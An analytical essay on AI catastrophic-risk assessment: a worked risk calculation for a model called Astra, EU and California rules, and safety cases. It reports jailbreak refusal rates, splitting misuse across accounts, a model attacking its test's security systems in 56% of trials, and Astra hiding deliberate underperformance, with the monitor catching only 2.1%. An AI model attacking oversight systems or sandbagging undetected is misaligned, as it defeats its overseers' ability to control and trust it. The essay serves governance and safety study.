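If OpenAI had used a risk frequency, it would have done so after choosing its safeguards and before judging them sufficient. It had already named three catastrophic scenarios: an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system, disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the financial system that costs billions of dollars. For each, it assessed whether Astra reduces the skill, time, cost or effort an attack requires. To calculate a frequency, it would also have had to estimate how often people attempt such attacks and how often every safeguard fails.

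Here is a simplified calculation for one scenario. All the values are invented except the 8.5%:

| Step | Value | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers ask Astra for help | 1,000 times a year | Flagged accounts, and an estimate of attempts nobody noticed |
| Astra fails to refuse | 8.5% | Refusal rate for real attackers |
| The misuse monitor misses it | 5% | Tests on requests that Astra failed to refuse |
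| OpenAI doesn't stop the account in time | 20% | Outcomes of past cases |
| The attacker completes a working attack | 10% | Uplift studies and records of real attacks |
| The attack becomes a catastrophe | 1% | Models of how attacks spread and how defenders respond |

The product is 0.00085 per year, or about one catastrophe every 1,200 years. The 8.5% comes from a test in which Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber jailbreaks. The 95% confidence interval for the refusal rate is 88.4% to 94.4%, so sampling error alone could change the final frequency by only about a third in either direction.

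Whether the test resembles real use matters far more. OpenAI used attacker models to write prompts designed to defeat its earlier models, and it warns that the earlier models' scores don't represent ordinary traffic. Real attackers can also keep trying. If ten attempts were independent, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or 59%, and the calculated frequency would rise to one catastrophe in 170 years. OpenAI also ran a test that counts the model as successful only if it withstands every attempt, which is closer to what a PRA needs.

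An attacker might avoid refusals altogether. OpenAI notes that someone can combine individually permissible steps across several accounts and products to cause harm. This route would need its own event tree, because the model may have no reason to refuse any single step. Refusals and monitors may also fail together. For biology, OpenAI trains them separately to make this less likely, but only testing them together can show how well this works.

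Estimating the harm that Astra causes on its own initiative requires different data. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI set up simulated cyber tests in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. If OpenAI ran 300 such tests, the upper bound on Astra's rate would be 1% in situations like these. An analyst would also need to know how often such situations arise in real use, and whether Astra recognised that it was being tested. Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the system card's discussion of these limits, noting that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

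A limit of one catastrophe in 20,000 years would have blocked the release, since the invented figure was one in 1,200 years. But the attempt rate and the last two probabilities could each be wrong by a factor of ten or more, so the calculation couldn't have established whether the risk was below the limit. OpenAI could still have used it to decide what to measure. For example, before release a developer can test how often the monitor fails on requests that Astra didn't refuse.

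A qualitative judgment can also stop a release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Outsiders can see that another model passed and Astra didn't, but not how much riskier Astra was or how close the other model came to failing.

### What the law asks for

Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Jackson and colleagues explain that the Code's Measure 3.3, on risk modeling, applies to the most advanced models. Developers who sign the Code must also estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk to society. They can give the estimate as a number, a range or in words, such as "unlikely" for probability and "high" for impact.

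Signatories must then decide whether each risk is acceptable, and may proceed only if they find that the risks are. They set their own risk tiers and add a safety margin. They must define the tiers in terms of capabilities, but may supplement them with risk estimates. A company could therefore adopt a frequency limit under the Code, but the Code doesn't require or specify one.

Ziosi and colleagues note that general risk management standards call for organisations to set their criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage. These criteria need not include a probability. For example, a criterion might be that no single failure may cause a death, which engineers can check by examining the design. A company can also adopt "sufficiently minimized" as a criterion in advance, but that is much harder for an outsider to check.

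California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also be of a listed type, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

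The figures of 50 people and $1 billion define severity but don't limit probability. Suppose one model would cause an incident with 60 deaths once in ten years, and another would cause the same incident once in a million years. A frequency limit of one incident in 10,000 years would rule out the first model and allow the second, whereas under SB 53 the developer has to judge whether each risk is "foreseeable and material". A regulator who wanted a frequency limit could use the law's definition to decide which incidents to count, but would still have to choose how often to allow them.

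| | Severity | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Judgment that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| EU Code of Practice | Estimated by the developer | A number, range or word |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion | "Foreseeable and material" |

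OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with these rules, acknowledges that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. A financial intrusion that costs $5 billion would exceed the minimum damage in California's definition but fall far below the level of severe harm in the Preparedness Framework, so the same model would have a different top-level risk frequency under each definition.

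A state may act on incidents that have already happened. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". He also accused the company of putting growth ahead of safety. The allegations concern what OpenAI's systems and staff did, not whether a risk estimate exceeded a limit.

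### Safety cases

In a safety case, a company uses evidence to argue that its system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. Feakins and colleagues trace the method's formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The company divides its main claim into smaller ones, explains why these support it, and attaches evidence to each. Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram so that a reviewer can find the weakest step.

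A PRA result can be evidence for one of these claims. If OpenAI had argued for Astra's release in this way, the supporting claims might have been:

- The calculated frequency of catastrophic cyberattacks is below the limit.
- The risk model includes every important way of attacking.
- The safeguards work as well in real use as in tests.
- OpenAI will notice and respond if any of this changes.

Only the first claim rests directly on the probabilistic risk assessment. If a reviewer finds a route of attack that the assessment left out, the frequency already calculated no longer supports the release. A safety case can also omit the frequency and argue, for example, that a model isn't capable of causing the harm.

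Feakins and colleagues criticise one published outline of such an argument for giving no reasoning to connect its evidence to the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. A low score on hacking tests would support this claim only if the tests covered the relevant attacks and the model performed as well as it could. Astra's ability to hide deliberate underperformance shows why a developer has to argue for the second condition.

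In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring structured safety documentation before developers continue any reinforcement learning run, in which a model is rewarded for successful behaviour, for the most advanced models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". The company doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because models behave in new ways at each level of capability. Its initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misbehaviour. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release.

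The proposal to make a separate safety case for each stage of development partly addresses safety engineers' complaint that AI developers argue for safety only once a model is finished. But Feakins and colleagues, who wrote before the proposal, also object to separate cases because decisions at one stage affect the others. If a training method makes a model's reasoning harder to read, for example, the safety case for training might still hold while the monitors needed for release become less effective.

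They also argue that the more capable an AI system is, the more it matters that a careful organisation runs it. They therefore reject the suggestion that arguments about a company's culture and training are relevant only to less capable AI. The Hugging Face incident supports their view, since staff saw an alert and advised against stopping the test.

Engineers use the term "paper safety" for a safety case that only justifies a decision already made. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt goes further and argues that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence, because writing a safety case distorts how they reason about that evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that making a proper safety case involves collecting evidence of risk throughout development. Whether an AI company does this depends partly on who can examine its safety case.

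OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes agreements it signed in November 2026 with four outside organisations to examine its models and safeguards. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that they don't get the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. One of the assessors, Apollo Research, will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it.

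The claim about internal use depends on the claim about detection. If a perfect monitor detects no subversion attempts in a million tasks, the 95% upper bound on their rate is three in a million. But when OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a programming test and evade detection, the first layer of its production monitor caught only 2.1% of the cases. If it were equally poor at catching subversion, a million tasks with no detected attempts would provide only as much evidence as 21,000 tasks checked by a perfect monitor, and the bound would rise to one in 7,000.
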